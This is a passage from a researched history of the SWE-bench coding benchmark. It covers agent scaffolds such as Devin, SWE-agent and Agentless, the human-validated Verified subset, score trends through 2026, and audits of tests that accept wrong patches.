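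Claude 2 had scored 1.96% with keyword search and 4.80% when given the right files. Cognition acknowledged that neither score was strictly comparable with Devin's, because Devin searched the repository for itself. The company also did not name the language models inside Devin, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from a better model and how much from the agent loop.

One scikit-learn task shows how the loop could help. The issue suggested adding a line of code that used a variable before it existed. Devin copied the suggestion, ran the tests, got an error and corrected the file. A model with a single attempt would have submitted the faulty version. On another scikit-learn task, Devin had to add the same option to all the project's datasets, but it missed two and scored zero.

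In a separate experiment, Cognition gave Devin the tests that would grade its work, and Devin resolved 23% of 100 tasks. Its ordinary score was therefore probably low partly because an issue often doesn't specify exactly what the tests will check.

### The dispute over Devin's demonstrations

Wu had also written that Devin could do real jobs from Upwork, a website for freelance work, and Cognition published a video of one. About a month later, the host of the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs accused the company of lying about it, as 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying* reports. The customer had asked for detailed instructions for running some existing image-recognition models on a rented Amazon server. Cognition had given Devin only the first sentence of the request, which did not mention the instructions. In the video, Devin fixed an error in a file that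 it had created itself. The job took Devin many hours, while the host did what the customer had asked for in about 30 minutes.

These criticisms were about the video, not the benchmark score. Cognition had published Devin's patches and the program that graded them, so others could rerun the tests.

Answer.AI, a research company, later gave Devin 20 tasks from its own work over a month. It reported 3 successes, 14 failures and 3 inconclusive results in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (2025). All five attempts to change an existing project, the type of work closest to SWE-bench, failed. In one of these, a team member gave up on Devin after several hours and wrote the feature without it in about 90 minutes. In another task, Devin spent more than a day trying to set up several programs in a way the hosting service did not support.

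Twenty tasks are too few to measure a success rate reliably, and some depended on Answer.AI's own programming tools, which Devin handled badly. Still, Devin's 3 successes out of 20 are much closer to its SWE-bench score than to what one would expect from an "AI software engineer".

### SWE-agent's commands

The SWE-bench team was also building an agent, called SWE-agent. According to the SWE-bench website, the team first presented it on 1 April 2024, 20 days after Devin's launch. The benchmark's documentation calls it the first agent for software engineering, though Devin came earlier. But SWE-agent was open source and the team disclosed which models it used, so it is much better evidence than Devin of what made the difference.

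Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) observed in *SWE-agent* that human programmers work with editors designed for people, while a language model usually gets a plain Linux command line. Models did badly with the command line. They opened folders one by one, received hundreds of irrelevant search results, and got no warning when an edit broke the code. The team therefore designed a small set of commands for language models, which it called an agent-computer interface.

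As in ReAct, the model writes a thought and one command per turn. Ordinary Linux commands still work, and SWE-agent adds its own:

- **Searching.** `find_file` looks for file names, and `search_file` and `search_dir` look for text in one file or in a whole folder. If a search has more than 50 results, SWE-agent shows none of them and suggests a narrower search.
- **Viewing.** `open` displays 100 lines of a file with line numbers, the file's total length and the number of lines above and below. `scroll_up`, `scroll_down` and `goto` move this window.
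- **Editing.** `edit` replaces a range of lines with new text and then displays the result.

If the faulty line of `split_bill` in the expense program were line 12, the model could repair it with one command:

```text
edit 12:12
    share, extra = divmod(total, people)
    return [share + 1] * extra + [share] * (people - extra)
end_of_edit
```

Before an edit took effect, a linter (a program that looks for errors in code without running it) checked the new version. If the model left out a bracket, for example, SWE-agent discarded the edit, showed the error along with the lines before and after the change, and asked the model to try again. John Yang's colleagues told Forward Future that he suggested the linter after the team had struggled with faulty edits for weeks. The team had originally aimed for a score of 6% with the agent.

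SWE-agent also keeps the prompt short by reducing every result older than the last five to a single line. When a command produces no output, a message confirms that it ran successfully. Without this message, models of the time tended to act as if the command had never run, according to the SWE-bench team's post *Show HN* (2025). The models also repeated failed commands word for word.

With GPT-4 Turbo and a budget of $4 per task, SWE-agent resolved 286 of the 2,294 tasks, or 12.47%. Devin's score was slightly higher, but the difference is within its margin of error. With Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, SWE-agent scored 10.46%.

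A typical run began with a search for the relevant code or a short script to reproduce the bug. From the fifth turn on, the model mostly alternated between editing and running code. Successful runs took a median of 12 steps, while failed runs averaged 21. Editing remained difficult even with the special command, and the linter rejected at least one edit in 51.7% of runs. A model that began an edit eventually got it right 90.5% of the time, but after one rejected attempt the chance fell to 57.2%. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the failures on SWE-bench Lite by cause. About half came from fixes that were wrong or too narrow, and 23.4% came from a series of failed edits.

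### What each part of the interface contributed

To find out which features mattered, the team ran ablations, changing one feature at a time and running GPT-4 Turbo again on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite.

| Version of SWE-agent | Resolved |
|---|---|
| Standard | 18.0% |
| Edit command without the linter | 15.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| No search commands | 15.7% |
| Search that shows one result at a time | 12.0% |
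| Window of 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Whole file shown at once | 12.7% |
| Full history kept in the prompt | 15.0% |
| No worked example in the prompt | 16.3% |

The edit command made the largest difference. Without it, the model had to rewrite whole files or use a Linux tool that is awkward for multi-line changes.

A search command that showed one result at a time, as many text editors do, led to a lower score than having no search command. The model tended to look at every match until it ran out of money or context. Showing the whole file also lowered the score, which fits the earlier finding that extra code distracted models in the retrieval tests.

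The smaller effects are less certain. A difference of 3 points on Lite is only nine tasks, and the team found that the same agent often solved different tasks from one run to the next, although its average score changed little.

### The same model with and without an agent

Yang and colleagues also reported GPT-4 Turbo's results in simpler set-ups. The costs are averages for the Lite tasks that each system solved.

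| Set-up with GPT-4 Turbo | Lite | Full benchmark | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval and one attempt | 2.67% | 1.31% | $0.13 |
| Plain command line in a loop | 7.33% | Not tested | $0.79 |
| The same with a worked example | 11.00% | Not tested | $1.46 |
| SWE-agent | 18.00% | 12.47% | $1.67 |

On the full benchmark, the agent resolved more than nine times as many tasks as retrieval did. This comparison is fair only if both scores come from the same version of the model, which they almost certainly do. Yang and colleagues state that all their GPT-4 Turbo results used gpt-4-1106-preview. The retrieval score of 1.31% also appears in a later edition of the paper by Jimenez and colleagues, though they give the model's name only as "GPT-4-turbo".

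The comparison used GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released on 6 November 2023, four weeks after SWE-bench appeared. Jimenez and colleagues had first tested an older version of GPT-4, from June 2023, which resolved none of its 574 tasks with retrieval. The comparison shows how much the set-up mattered for the slightly later model, but not what the older one would have scored as an agent.

The patch format was one of several things that changed between retrieval and SWE-agent. With retrieval, only 26.9% of GPT-4 Turbo's patches could be applied to the code. If the others had also applied and had succeeded at the same rate, its score would have been about 4.9%. Formatting therefore probably explains less than half of the gap between retrieval and SWE-agent. The rest came from searching, running code and correcting mistakes.

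Most of this improvement did not require special commands. On Lite, a plain command line in a loop raised the score from 2.67% to 11.00% when the prompt included a worked example. SWE-agent's interface added another 7 points. The paper's introduction reports that SWE-agent beat a plain command line by 10.7 points, but that comparison uses the version without the worked example.

The effect also depended on the model. Claude 3 Opus rose from 3.79% with retrieval to 10.46% in SWE-agent, less than a threefold increase. It scored higher than GPT-4 Turbo with retrieval but lower as an agent, so the retrieval scores did not predict which of the two would make the better agent. When Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 3 Opus only the code around the lines that the real fix had changed, it scored 9.39% with one attempt. For this model, the main benefit of the agent loop may have been finding the code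 to change.

### Agentless and the fixed procedure

Many developers concluded that an agent needed freedom to choose its own steps. Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, questioned this. They pointed out that an agent can take 30 or 40 turns on one issue, that an early mistake can spoil everything after it, and that people have trouble finding the turn where a run went wrong. Their system calls a language model many times, but the order of the steps is always the same:

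1. The model gets the issue and a list of the project's files, without their contents, and names the files most likely to need changes. A search for code with a similar meaning to the issue adds more.
2. For each of these files, it gets only the headings of the classes and functions, and picks the ones worth reading.
3. It reads those in full and chooses the exact places to edit.
4. It writes several candidate patches.
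5. It writes several tests meant to reproduce the reported bug. The program runs them on the original code and keeps the best one.
6. The program runs this test and the project's existing tests on the candidates, ranks them and submits the top one.

In the missing-cent example, step 1 might return the file that prints statements and the file that contains `split_bill`. Step 2 would then show the function's name without its code, and the name should be reason enough to inspect the function.

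Agentless resolved 96 of the 300 Lite tasks, or 32.0%, at an average cost of $0.70. No open-source agent had done better. SWE-agent had scored 18.0% on the same tasks at more than twice the cost, but Agentless came out after newer models such as GPT-4o, so the gap can't be attributed to its procedure alone. Xia and colleagues also found that 4.3% of Lite issues contained the exact fix and 10.0% lacked critical information, which made some tasks easier or harder than they should have been.

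This result changes what the comparison between retrieval and SWE-agent implies. To do much better than the first scores, a model needed a way to narrow the search, several tries and some tests to choose between them, but it did not need to run freely. In 2022, AlphaCode had generated many programs and filtered them by running them, so at least part of this method was familiar when SWE-bench appeared.

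By the summer of 2024, OpenAI was using SWE-bench in its safety assessments. Its GPT-4o system card, published in August, reported a score of 19%. GPT-4o was newer than GPT-4 Turbo, and the scaffold may also have differed, so this score can't separate progress in models from progress in scaffolds.

### How long the delay was

The table gives the delay from each possible starting point. ReAct's dates are approximate.

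| Starting point | Date | Until SWE-bench's release | Until Devin's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex paper | 7 July 2021 | 825 days | 979 days |
| ReAct | October 2022 | about 12 months | about 17 months |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 210 days | 364 days |
| AutoGPT | 30 March 2023 | 194 days | 348 days |
| SWE-bench | 10 October 2023 | – | 154 days |

AutoGPT's release is the most useful point from which to measure the delay for agents, because it made this new way of using models widely known. A suitable benchmark, SWE-bench, appeared a little over six months later, and the first published score for an agent on it came five months after that.

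### The case that SWE-bench was late

Between AutoGPT's release and SWE-bench's in October 2023, the only evidence on whether an agent could fix a bug in a real project came from reviews, anecdotes and partial tests. SWE-bench was late in the sense that the public was using agents before anyone measured this ability.

An earlier benchmark would probably have shown very low scores, given how AutoGPT did on shopping and household games. Even a low score in April 2023 would have been useful, because it would have corrected some of the publicity and provided a baseline for later results.

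Counting the delay from Codex makes it look much worse than it was, because the models of 2021 had little ability to repair whole repositories, so there was little for a benchmark to measure.

### The case that SWE-bench was early

One could equally argue that SWE-bench came before the models were ready. The best of them resolved under 2% of the tasks, and GPT-4 resolved none. When every score is close to zero, a benchmark can hardly rank systems or show small improvements. Jimenez and colleagues acknowledged that the low scores made SWE-bench useful for tracking long-term progress but might intimidate people building early systems. They released the Lite subset partly for this reason.

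Such a slow start is common. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, studied how the best scores changed on 654 benchmarks for language and computer vision. They sorted 1,079 score histories by shape: scores grew steadily in 460, came close to their ceiling soon after the start in 378, and stayed nearly flat for a while before rising sharply in 241. SWE-bench began like the last group, though its flat period lasted only five months.

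It is also reasonable to accept low initial scores in exchange for a benchmark that lasts. Ott and colleagues found that a large share of benchmarks quickly approached saturation.

This argument wrongly treats 1.96% as the limit of what models could do. GPT-4 Turbo scored even lower with retrieval, at 1.31%, but resolved 12.47% of the tasks as an agent, without further training.

### The case that the first test hid the ability

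For the 127 days between GPT-4 Turbo's release and Devin's launch, developers had paid access to a model that could resolve about 12% of SWE-bench in a suitable scaffold, but the best published score was 1.96%. Some of the model's ability therefore went unmeasured, even though the right benchmark already existed.

The team could have tried an agent from the beginning, since Yang and colleagues adapted their plain command-line set-up from InterCode, an earlier benchmark by John Yang. But according to the SWE-bench page for a later, simplified leaderboard, the team initially wanted to evaluate language models rather than agents. The score of 1.96% was correct for the set-up they used, and it became misleading only when people read it as a measure of everything the models could do.

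The evidence is weaker for October 2023 itself. Running Claude 2 and the June version of GPT-4 in SWE-agent would be a direct check, but Yang and colleagues reported results only for GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. They tried other models, including Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, but these performed poorly as agents even with a good scaffold. The older GPT-4 might therefore have gained much less from SWE-agent than GPT-4 Turbo did.

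The team later wrote that SWE-agent had shown that the models of early 2024 were good enough to resolve up to 20% of the issues. Epoch AI goes further and judges that scores on the later Verified subset depend as much on the scaffold as on the model's ability.

The evidence suggests that SWE-bench came about six months late, since the public was already using agents, and that for at least four more months its first scores understated what a good agent could do. The argument that it was early holds only for models that had to answer in one step.

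### Building environments that run

Much of the six months went into making old software run. Yang told Snorkel AI in *Benchtalks #2* (2026) that he and Carlos Jimenez sketched the idea on a whiteboard in one day in June 2023, then spent three or four months making the results reproducible. In *Introducing SWE-smith* (2025), Yang wrote that collecting the pull requests took one week and building the environments took ten. Those ten weeks are more than a third of the 194 days.

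In a typical case he described, the installation instructions for a project from 2021 fail because newer versions of its libraries are incompatible with it. After someone finds the right versions by date, a system file turns out to be missing, or a package no longer exists. Setting up one environment could take 45 minutes if all went well, and he gave up on some projects entirely.

Jimenez had suggested using Docker, but Yang rejected it as too heavy, which made part of this work harder. Yang later called the resulting problems his own fault, and the team needed another eight weeks to rebuild the system for the Verified subset.

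The work of setting up environments explains why the benchmark took about four months to build once the idea existed, but not why nobody started earlier. At least two months passed between AutoGPT and the whiteboard sketch, and ten weeks of work by a few researchers would have been a small expense for a large AI company.

### Context windows and weak models

Most models, including nearly all the open ones, had context windows too short for the simplest version of the test. In 84.1% of the tasks, the files that needed changing fit in GPT-4's window of 32,768 tokens.

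An agent can work with a smaller context window because it can read a file in pieces, but even Llama 3's window of 8,000 tokens was too small for SWE-agent. Short context windows are therefore a good explanation for the delay in 2021 and 2022, but a weaker one for mid-2023, when most of the necessary files already fit in GPT-4's window.

Weak models discouraged people too. Yang recalled comments at the release that the task seemed impossible and that models might never manage it. But in April 2023, ChatGPT had already fixed almost half of a selection of Defects4J bugs when given the faulty function. Researchers therefore had some reason to think harder repairs were worth testing. Low scores would not have prevented them from publishing a benchmark, since SWE-bench was published despite them.

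### What researchers had reason to work on

Research incentives may also help explain the delay, though the evidence is indirect. Ott and colleagues note that rewards such as getting papers accepted depend heavily on beating the best existing score. A researcher who built a harder test than HumanEval might get scores near zero and have no competitors to beat.

New benchmarks also often fail to catch on. Of the 3,765 benchmarks in the study, only 51% had results from three or more points in time. Ott and colleagues compared 20 popular datasets with 20 unpopular ones. Half of the popular datasets had a first or last author from a leading company or university, compared with a fifth of the unpopular ones. Seven of the popular datasets had their own leaderboard, compared with none of the unpopular ones. These are correlations in a small sample, and the data predate coding agents.

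Jimenez and colleagues cited this study when explaining why they had built SWE-bench. They said existing benchmarks had become saturated and no longer showed what the best models could and couldn't do. Yang described a more practical motive to Snorkel AI. After InterCode, he felt that problems like HumanEval's had little to do with a programmer's daily work. He and Jimenez could not pay people to write tests, as OpenAI had done for HumanEval, so they looked for existing tests in public projects.

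SWE-bench had a leaderboard, and anyone could submit results through a pull request with records of the runs, as *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) describes. But it attracted little interest before Cognition launched Devin. Latent Space reports that someone at the company emailed Yang two weeks before the launch to say that they had a good score. A race between developers followed. By June 2026, Yang and his colleagues had accepted more than 300 entries.

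## August 2024: The human-validated subset and the rise in scores

On 5 August 2024, the best agents on the leaderboard resolved 20% of the tasks in SWE-bench and 43% of those in SWE-bench Lite. While testing the benchmark for its own use, OpenAI had found that some tasks were hard or impossible to pass, even with a good fix. On 13 August it released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human programmers had checked. Jimenez, Yang and the rest of the SWE-bench team worked on it with OpenAI.

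### Why OpenAI reviewed the tasks

OpenAI's interest came from its Preparedness Framework, a policy that ties safety measures to its models' measured abilities. One risk OpenAI tracked was model autonomy, and the ability to complete software engineering tasks without help was a key part of that risk's "Medium" level. OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several tests to track that level. If the benchmark underestimated models' abilities, a model could reach the level without the company noticing.

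OpenAI gave three reasons to think that SWE-bench did this. Many tests were too specific, or checked something unrelated to the issue. Many issues were too vague to make clear what the fix should do. The old software was sometimes so hard to install reliably that tests failed regardless of the patch.

One scikit-learn task has the first two faults. A user noticed that a text-processing tool accepted an option called `copy` but ignored it, and asked whether they had missed something. The real pull request marked the option for removal in a later version. Its test checks that anyone who uses the option gets a warning with exact wording, including two version numbers. Contributors had settled on that wording in the pull request discussion, which the agent can't see. An agent that made the option work would have scored zero on the task, even though it had solved the user's problem.

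OpenAI also recognized that scaffolds built by outside developers could greatly raise a model's score. GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite ranged from 2.7% with early retrieval to 28.3% with a scaffold called CodeR. Because a better scaffold can appear at any time, the framework called for repeated tests before, during and after training.

### How the reviewers judged a task

OpenAI recruited 93 developers with experience in Python, who reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, about three quarters of the benchmark. Each developer first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled themselves. The reviewers did not have to be experts in the 12 projects, but they had time to get to know each codebase. Three of them judged each task separately, on two main questions:

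- Does the issue leave out information that a fair test would need to give?
- Do the fail-to-pass tests reject valid fixes?

They answered on a scale from 0 to 3, where 0 and 1 meant at most a minor problem and 2 and 3 meant a severe one. The reviewer whose notes OpenAI published gave a SymPy task 0 on both questions. The task's issue includes a short piece of code that crashes, and its test runs the same expression and checks the answer.

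The reviewers also estimated how long a developer would need for the fix, assuming the task had no faults. They could report any other major problem, such as tests that a wrong fix could easily pass.

For each question OpenAI used the most severe of the three labels. If d₁, d₂ and d₃ are the labels for the description and t₁, t₂ and t₃ those for the tests, the rule was

```text
keep the task if   max(d₁, d₂, d₃) ≤ 1
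            and    max(t₁, t₂, t₃) ≤ 1
            and    nobody reported another major problem
```

A task was removed if any of its three reviewers objected to it. If each reviewer wrongly objected to 10% of sound tasks, independently of the others, the three together would remove about 27% of the sound tasks (1 − 0.9³). OpenAI accepted such losses because it wanted to be confident in the tasks that remained.

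The reviewers objected to the issue in 38.3% of tasks and to the tests in 61.1%. The rule removed 68.3% of tasks, including those with other problems. The first two figures add up to 99.4%, so at least 31% of all tasks must have had both faults. Unfair tests were probably the more common complaint because the original contributors had written the tests to check their own fix and had no reason to allow for others.

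About 540 tasks remained. In the last step, OpenAI dropped only about 40 of them, keeping as many as it could of those estimated to take more than an hour and filling the other places at random.

### Why GPT-4o's score doubled

OpenAI then ran GPT-4o once in each of several open-source scaffolds. The model did best with Agentless, resolving 16% of the tasks in the original benchmark and 33.2% of those in the Verified subset.

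Some of this gain could have come from easier tasks. The reviewers estimated that 77.8% of the original tasks would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, compared with 91% of the Verified ones. This larger share of short tasks accounts for at most 2.7 of the 17.2 points gained. Even if GPT-4o had solved none of the longer tasks, its success rate on the short ones would have been 16/0.778, or 20.6%, which works out to 18.7% on a benchmark with 91% short tasks. A shift within the short tasks, towards those that take a few minutes, could account for some more of the gain.

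OpenAI checked this by comparing scores on tasks with the same estimated time. Within these time ranges, scores were higher on Verified than on the original benchmark, most clearly in the two shortest ranges, which had the most tasks. If Verified had only contained more short tasks, scores within each range would have stayed the same, as they roughly did between the original benchmark and Lite.

That is good evidence that removing faulty tasks mattered most, but it doesn't show that all those tasks were impossible. The score on the original benchmark is an average over the tasks that would pass the review (31.7%) and those that would fail it (68.3%). If GPT-4o resolved 33.2% of the first group, it must have resolved about 8% of the second to reach 16% overall. Some rejected tasks were evidently just harder to interpret. Programmers often have to work out what a vague complaint means, and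 the subset tests this less than the original did. The comparison by estimated time can't show this difference, because the reviewers estimated times as if every issue were clear.

### The 500 tasks

Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, reviewed the subset for Epoch AI. Nearly half the tasks come from Django, up from 37% in the original benchmark. Five projects (Django, SymPy, Sphinx, Matplotlib and scikit-learn) supply over 80% of the tasks, and the five smallest together supply about 8%. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier, and a few are 12 years old.

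Most of the fixes are small:

| Estimated time for an experienced engineer | Share of tasks | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 39% | 5 |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 52% | 14 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 8% | 50 |
| Over 4 hours | 3 tasks | Not given |

These figures imply an average of about 14 lines for the tasks under four hours. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) gives about 17 for a sample of the reference fixes. Both are roughly half the original benchmark's 32.8 lines.

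The time estimates may be too low, since they are for an engineer who already knows the codebase. METR had engineers fix four of the tasks in the shortest range, which took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Brand and Denain caution that the sample is tiny and that nobody recorded how well the engineers knew the projects. The estimates still rank the tasks sensibly, because longer estimates go with larger fixes.

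An Amazon analysis that Brand and Denain cite found that 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, 9% are feature requests and 4% reorganise existing code. Two steps in the selection process favour small bugs. SWE-bench had only taken pull requests that came with tests, and OpenAI's reviewers then removed issues that needed more context.

Some issues suggest a fix. Aleithan and colleagues called this "solution leak" and thought it made the benchmark unrealistic. Brand and Denain disagreed, because many open-source projects ask users to suggest a fix when they report a bug. The suggestion does still make the task easier. Brand and Denain concluded that very high scores would be strong evidence that models could fix small and medium-sized problems in Python projects by themselves, but noted that most software engineers work on private code that no model has seen.

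### The best scores from 2024 to 2026

The table gives leading scores at each stage. Anthropic's 2026 results are averages over five trials, though the setup for Claude Mythos Preview is not specified here.

| Date | System | Scaffold or tester | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | Agentless, run by OpenAI | 33.2% |
| Early 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Custom scaffold | 70.2% |
| About August 2025 | Not named by OpenAI | Not named | 74.9% |
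| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Reported by Anthropic | 80.9% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Run by Anthropic | 93.9% |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Run by Anthropic | 95.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Run by Anthropic | 96.0% |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | mini-SWE-agent, run by Vals AI | 97.0% |

In the first year the best score rose by about 42 points, an average of 3.5 a month. Elaborate scaffolds also became less necessary. In July 2025 the SWE-bench team announced that mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines of Python, had reached 65%. It gives the model a plain command line, without SWE-agent's special commands.

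Then progress slowed. In February 2026 OpenAI pointed out that the best score had gone from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Claude Opus 4.5 had already reached 80.9% in November 2025, which Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.5* called a new high. Its successor, Opus 4.6, scored 80.8% in February. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues*, a compilation of Anthropic's results, lists Opus 4.6 at 81.42%. In that series, successive results rose by 9 to 16 points at first and later by less than 4.

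OpenAI asked whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It audited tasks that its o3 model often failed, found faulty tests in many of them, and stopped reporting the score.

Six weeks later, Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, in a system card that R&amp;D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) dates to 7 April. The share of failed tasks had fallen from 19.1% to 6.1%, so the plateau at 81% was not the limit. A commenter on LessWrong's *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* called the result a "huge discontinuous jump". The commenter had expected scores to level off well below 100% and had not been sure that one this high was possible.

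Other models soon caught up. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published on 28 May, reported a score of 88.6%. Less than two weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reported 95% and 95.5%. In July, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported 96.0% but no longer included the benchmark in its summary table.

Brand and Denain had estimated that 5 to 10% of the Verified tasks were faulty, which would suggest a ceiling of 90 to 95%, but some scores have reached 96 and 97%. Perhaps fewer tasks were faulty than they thought. A model can also pass an unfair test by guessing what the test's author wanted, or because it saw the real fix during training, and we can't tell from the score alone which explanation is right.

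Vals AI, which tests models from many developers, published results by estimated time on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. It ran all three models below in mini-SWE-agent:

| Estimated time | Tasks | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 84% | 88% | 98% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 65% | 75% | 97% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 26% | 40% | 90% |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | 33% | 0% | 100% |

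Opus 5 resolved 103 more tasks than Opus 4.5. More than half of these were in the 15-minute to one-hour range, and about 21 were in the one-to-four-hour range, where Opus 5's success rate was more than double that of Opus 4.5. The subset has so few long tasks that a large improvement on them hardly changes the total. Vals AI has since stopped running the benchmark on new models because it is saturated.

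### Why published scores are hard to compare

Before 2026, the scaffold could affect a score as much as a new generation of models. DeepSeek reported 57.6% for its R1-0528 model in Agentless, while Epoch AI measured 33% with its own tools. GPT-4o scored 23% in SWE-agent and 33.2% in Agentless. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 70.2% with a custom scaffold and 62.3% without it. Brand and Denain found that some models often failed to use Epoch AI's tools correctly, which ruined the run. They also noted that developers tune their models for some scaffolds more than others.

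The main leaderboard doesn't control for this. It accepts simple loops, retrieval systems and systems that make several attempts and review them, as the SWE-bench website explains. The site therefore has a separate "bash only" ranking for comparing the models themselves (bash is a standard Linux command line). Vals AI's use of mini-SWE-agent serves the same purpose, and its results can be set beside those that Anthropic reported:

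| Model | Reported by Anthropic | Vals AI, mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 78.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 88.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |

The two sets of results differ by up to 4.5 points for the older models and by at most one point for the newer ones. This fits the earlier evidence that scaffolds matter most when tasks are hard for the model.

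A more elaborate scaffold doesn't always help. In Vals AI's tests, GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% in Claude Code. The mini-SWE-agent runs cost two to three times as much and took about four times as long, so the models may have scored higher there because they did more work.

Scores also depend on the number of attempts. Some scaffolds generate several patches and submit the one that looks best, which raises both the score and the cost. Brand and Denain recommend looking at scores for a single attempt, because these are closer to what the user of a coding tool gets. Averaging over five trials, as Anthropic does, makes the result less dependent on luck without giving the model extra chances to solve a task.

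Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has safeguards that redirect some requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Fable 5's 95% score is therefore for the model and its safeguards together, not for the underlying model alone.

Developers have also used different numbers of tasks. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 tasks, and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 and later models on all 500. Epoch AI itself uses 484. It leaves out 16 that don't run reliably on its computers, partly because some of the installation problems that OpenAI set out to fix in 2024 remain. For example, a test may need internet access, or the required versions of some libraries may be incompatible.

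Leaving out tasks probably has little effect on scores in practice. Epoch AI calculated that without the 16 tasks it excluded, GPT-5 Mini's score on the "bash only" leaderboard would change from 59.9% to 59.8%, and other systems had solved 11 of the 16 at least once. In principle, the effect could be larger. A system that resolved 75% of 477 tasks could have scored anywhere from 71.6% to 76.2% on the full 500, depending on how it did on the other 23. Small differences also matter more near the top of the scale. On Vals AI's final list, the second and third systems, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, were only three and four tasks behind Claude Opus 5.

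## Tests that pass wrong fixes and reject right ones

The tests behind a SWE-bench score can be wrong in two ways. If they accept a patch that is wrong or incomplete, the score goes up. If they reject a patch that solves the reported problem, it goes down. With each term measured as a share of all tasks:

```text
reported score = truly solved + wrong patches accepted − right patches rejected
```

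When OpenAI's reviewers selected the Verified subset in 2024, they looked for tests that reject valid fixes, but neither of their two main questions was about tests that accept wrong ones.

### Passing patches checked by hand

In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) examined patches that SWE-agent had written with GPT-4 Turbo. Officially, these patches resolved 286 tasks, or 12.47% of the full benchmark. The researchers kept the 251 patches whose logs showed that every test had passed, and three of the researchers independently compared each patch with the human fix.

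| Finding | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Solution given in the issue or its comments | 82 | 32.67% |
| Incorrect fix | 32 | 12.75% |
| Incomplete fix | 37 | 14.74% |
| Changed different files or functions from the human fix | 9 | 3.59% |
| Correct, but different from the human fix | 76 | 30.27% |
| Correct, and more thorough than the human fix | 15 | 5.98% |

They blamed weak tests for the 78 patches (31.08%) that were incorrect, incomplete or in a different place from the human fix. One incomplete patch changed a Django safety check that stops certain code from running inside an event loop, a mechanism for handling many jobs at once. The human fix also handled the case where no event loop exists, but SWE-agent's patch did not, and no test covered that case.

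A solution in the issue text is a different problem from a weak test, because a system can copy it and produce a correct patch without working out the fix. One SymPy issue contained the exact code needed. Aleithan and colleagues also counted solutions in the comments, because they understood that models receive them. But systems tested on Verified in the way Epoch AI describes don't receive the comments, so they could not have copied solutions from them.

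The paper gives two corrected scores, 3.97% and 5.49%. The lower one matches the 91 patches in the last two rows of the table. The higher one matches the 126 patches left after subtracting the 160 suspicious ones from all 286, which treats the 35 unexamined patches as correct. Both scores also exclude the tasks with leaked solutions. Subtracting only the 78 patches blamed on weak tests gives 9.1%, so weak tests account for less than half of the drop.

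Some of the 78 may have been valid fixes. In one Django task, a user wanted to go through an ordered set in reverse. Django stores the set's items as the keys of a dictionary. The researchers called SWE-agent's patch incorrect because it reversed only the keys, while the human fix reversed the whole dictionary. But reversing a dictionary in Python returns only its keys, so the two patches, as described, would produce the same items. A patch also isn't necessarily wrong because it changes a different file from the human fix.

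The human-validated subset had the same weakness. SWE-agent had passed 112 of the Verified tasks, and Aleithan and colleagues judged 25 of those patches (22%) incorrect or incomplete. They also built a new set of 548 tasks from issues filed after October 2023, leaving out any issue that gave away its solution. Weak tests were still common in this set. On average, about two thirds of the passing patches from four systems did not fix the problem. That figure is less reliable than the others because the counts for two of the systems don't add up to their totals.

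### Patches that behave differently from the human fix

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, relied more on running code. They studied 877 passing patches from three agents that scored between 53.0% and 62.2% on Verified.

They first examined a known gap in SWE-bench's grading, which runs only the test files that the original contributor edited. When they ran all of each project's tests, except those that fail at random or only check coding style, 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed at least one test that the human fix passed. In one Django task, an agent changed how the software encodes a user's session data under an older setting, but the existing decoding function could not read the result. Counting such patches as correct had by itself inflated the three agents' scores by 4.5 points on average.

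The team built PatchDiff to find errors that no existing test covered. It gives a small OpenAI model the agent's patch, the human fix and the relevant code, and prompts the model to write tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. PatchDiff found such tests for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%).

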